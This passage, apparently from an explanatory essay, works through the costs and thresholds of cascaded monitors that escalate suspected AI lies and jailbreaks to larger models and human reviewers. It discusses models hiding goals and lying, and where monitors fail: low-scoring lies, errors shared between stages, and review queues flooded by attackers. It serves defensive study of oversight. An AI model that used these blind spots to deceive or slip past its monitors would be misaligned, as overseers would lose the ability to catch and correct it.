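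Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. A false alarm from the probe costs only a second check, which is why its threshold can be so low. The paper compares four designs, using a "serious jailbreak" to mean an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

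| Design | Extra computation (first design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

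The savings are clear, but the gain in security is uncertain. The last figure is based on one jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous design's rate, testers would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none nearly half the time.

### The uncertain middle or the highest scores?

Kramár and colleagues escalate the middle scores and flag the highest automatically. Anthropic's cascade escalates all high scores. To compare the two rules, imagine a probe that scores a million responses a day, of which 100 are lies:

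| Score | Honest responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 950,000 | 15 |
| Middle | 40,000 | 15 |
| High | 9,900 | 70 |

With the costs from before and a perfect reviewer, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Reviews | Honest responses blocked | Lies passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Block high scores, review the middle | 40,015 | 9,900 | 15 | 154,015 |
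| Review high scores, pass the rest | 9,970 | 0 | 30 | 39,970 |
| Review both high and middle scores | 49,985 | 0 | 15 | 64,985 |

Reviewing only the middle band of scores is worse than having no monitor, because nearly all the responses this policy blocks are honest. Under Chow's rule, a response in the middle band doesn't justify a review, because it has only a 0.04% probability of being a lie. That probability is 0.7% in the high band, so the responses with the highest scores are the uncertain ones in terms of probability.

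Escalating the cases with middling scores makes sense when bad cases are common, as they were in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, or when high scores are reliable enough to act on. Otherwise, the operator should escalate the highest-scoring cases first.

### A second route for unfamiliar cases

Both rules let through the 15 lies with low scores. The probe gives these responses a high probability of being honest, so abstaining on uncertain cases doesn't help. Since a linear probe's score doesn't measure how similar an input is to the training data, the monitor needs a separate check for that, such as the Mahalanobis distance. The simplest way to combine the two checks, which Hendrickx and colleagues describe, is to escalate a case if either one flags it.

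This second route has to meet the same standard as the first, which is at least one lie found for every 1,000 reviews. After review of the high scores, about 990,000 responses a day remain, with 30 lies among them. Suppose the unfamiliarity check selects 5,000 of these. It then has to find at least five lies. If lies are no more likely than other responses to look unfamiliar, it will find about 0.15. The check is therefore worthwhile only if lies that the probe misses are at least about 33 times as likely to look unfamiliar as the other responses that pass.

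Assume that it finds six, and that a larger model checks everything from both routes before people do. The larger model clears 98% of the honest cases but also 20% of the lies. The daily budget is then:

| Stage | Cases | Lies among them |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Escalated for a high score | 9,970 | 70 |
| Escalated as unfamiliar | 5,000 | 6 |
| Left for people after the larger model | 359 | 61 |

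At five minutes a case, four people can review 359 cases in a working day. Without the larger model, there would be 14,970 cases to review, which would take 156 people. The second route increased escalations by half and raised the number of lies that reached people from 56 to about 61.

Unfamiliar cases also arrive in bursts. If a new product feature raises their number from 5,000 to 50,000 in one day, about 1,260 cases will reach reviewers who have time for 384. The operator needs a rule for this in advance, such as reviewing the cases with the highest expected loss first. Recording which check escalated each case also helps, because a burst of unfamiliar logs calls for new training data, while a burst of high scores may mean an attack.

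Reviewers should also check a random sample of the responses that passed, because they would not otherwise see the lies that both routes miss. A small sample gives only a loose bound on how many there are. If reviewers find no lies in 1,000 random passes, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of passes are lies, which could still be almost 3,000 lies a day.

### What happens while a case waits?

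An abstention doesn't stop anything by itself. The operator has to decide whether to hold the action until someone has reviewed it, let it pass and keep a log for later review, or ask a person at once. Holding an action costs H for the delay. Letting it pass risks the part of the damage that a later review can't undo. If that part is u, holding is better when

H < p × u × L.

Suppose an agent's action has a 1% probability of being bad and L = 1000. If the action is an irreversible bank transfer, u is 1, and holding it is worthwhile if the delay does less than 10 units of harm. If the action is an edit to a file with a backup, u may be 0.05, and the harm from the delay has to be less than 0.5. The same monitor can therefore hold a payment but only log a file edit that has the same score.

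The person can also be the user, but asking an agent's user whether the agent is lying only helps if the user can check.

Chatrath and colleagues note that the way to test such rules depends on when people intervene. If people only accept or reject finished work, an operator can try different thresholds on stored records. If people intervene partway through a task, the intervention affects what the agent does next, so the operator has to run or simulate the task again for each rule.

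### When both stages make the same mistake

A second stage can correct the first only if it makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. This supports using probes and text monitors together, at least for requests about weapons.

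The effect of shared mistakes depends on how the stages are combined. Suppose each of two stages misses 10% of lies. If either stage can raise an alarm, the system misses 1% of lies when the stages' errors are independent and 10% when both stages miss the same lies. If both stages must flag a response, as in a cascade that escalates high scores, the system misses 19% when the errors are independent and 10% when both stages miss the same lies. Shared false alarms are the bigger problem in such a cascade, because the second stage then fails to clear the honest responses that the first one escalated.

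In their political questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues imagine an operator who has only models developed in China. If one of these models repeats an official falsehood, a second model with the same training will probably share the blind spot and accept it.

The second stage may also return no verdict because the model's provider blocks the request. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and another commercial model as monitors of AI agents, and all did worse than the best open-weight monitors because the providers blocked many of the requests. Escalated cases are especially likely to contain material that triggers such blocks. A cascade should treat a blocked request as an abstention, not as a sign that the case is harmless.

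### Reviewers who cannot see the lie

So far the reviewer has always been right. Suppose instead that the reviewer never objects to an honest response but catches only a share d of the lies. A review then costs R plus the expected cost of the lies it misses, p(1 − d)L. The limits become R/(dL) and (B − R)/(B + (1 − d)L):

| Share of lies the reviewer catches | Review when p is above | Block when p is above |
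|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 80% | 0.125% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | Never | 1% |

The lower limit barely changes at first, but the upper one falls sharply. If the reviewer misses one lie in five, blocking has a lower expected loss than review for any response with more than a 4.3% probability of being a lie.

People who read only a transcript may miss many lies that a probe would catch. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared matching denials from a model with a hidden goal and a model without it. A probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. A reviewer who sees nothing suspicious in the text would overrule nearly all of the correct alarms.

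The reviewer needs more evidence as well as more time. Gao points out that activations contain no information beyond the model's complete input. But that input may include a system prompt or tool results that the reviewer doesn't have, and the meaning of the activations can depend on how the developer trained the model. Reviewers should therefore be able to check the model's claims against logs and ask it the same question without the pressure to lie.

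McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from a new setting improved their probe, so an operator will want to train on the reviewers' decisions. But this training can pass the reviewers' mistakes on to the probe. If reviewers label every lie they can't see as honest, the probe will learn to miss the lies that only it could detect.

Research on learning to defer takes the reviewer's weaknesses into account. Madras and colleagues (2018) treated deferral as a way to make a person and a model more accurate together, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a method for training the classifier and the deferral rule jointly, as Doku recounts. The rule escalates a case when the reviewer's expected error, plus a penalty for asking, is smaller than the monitor's expected error. Under this rule, a monitor might send suspicious bank transfers to an accountant who can check them,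 but hold a model's claims about its own goals for a closer investigation.

A learned deferral rule has to be trained on cases that include both the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. For deception, correct answers are scarce, especially for the lies that reviewers miss. Kramár and colleagues mention learned deferral as a possible improvement on their two thresholds, but note that it makes training more complex, whereas thresholds work with any existing probe.

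### Does a monitor that abstains often protect anybody?

One objection to abstention is that a monitor can look accurate while leaving all the difficult cases to others. The 5% answer rate in the example from Zhang and colleagues would be an extreme case. But a high answer rate doesn't prove that the monitor is catching lies. In the daily budget above, the probe decides 98.5% of cases itself and passes all of them, so the system stops a lie only when the probe has abstained on it.

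The objection is right when nobody reviews the abstentions. If all 14,970 escalated cases pass, the total cost is 100,000, the same as with no monitor. If the operator blocks them all, the cost rises to 172,940, because 14,894 of them are honest. An attacker can exploit either default by flooding the queue with strange but harmless requests until the reviewers can't keep up.

Operators should therefore measure the whole system by the share of lies it stops, the number of honest responses it interrupts and the hours of review it needs. In the example, the probe and the unfamiliarity check escalate 76 of 100 lies, and the larger model passes 61 of those on to human reviewers. If the reviewers recognise half of these, the system stops about 30 lies.
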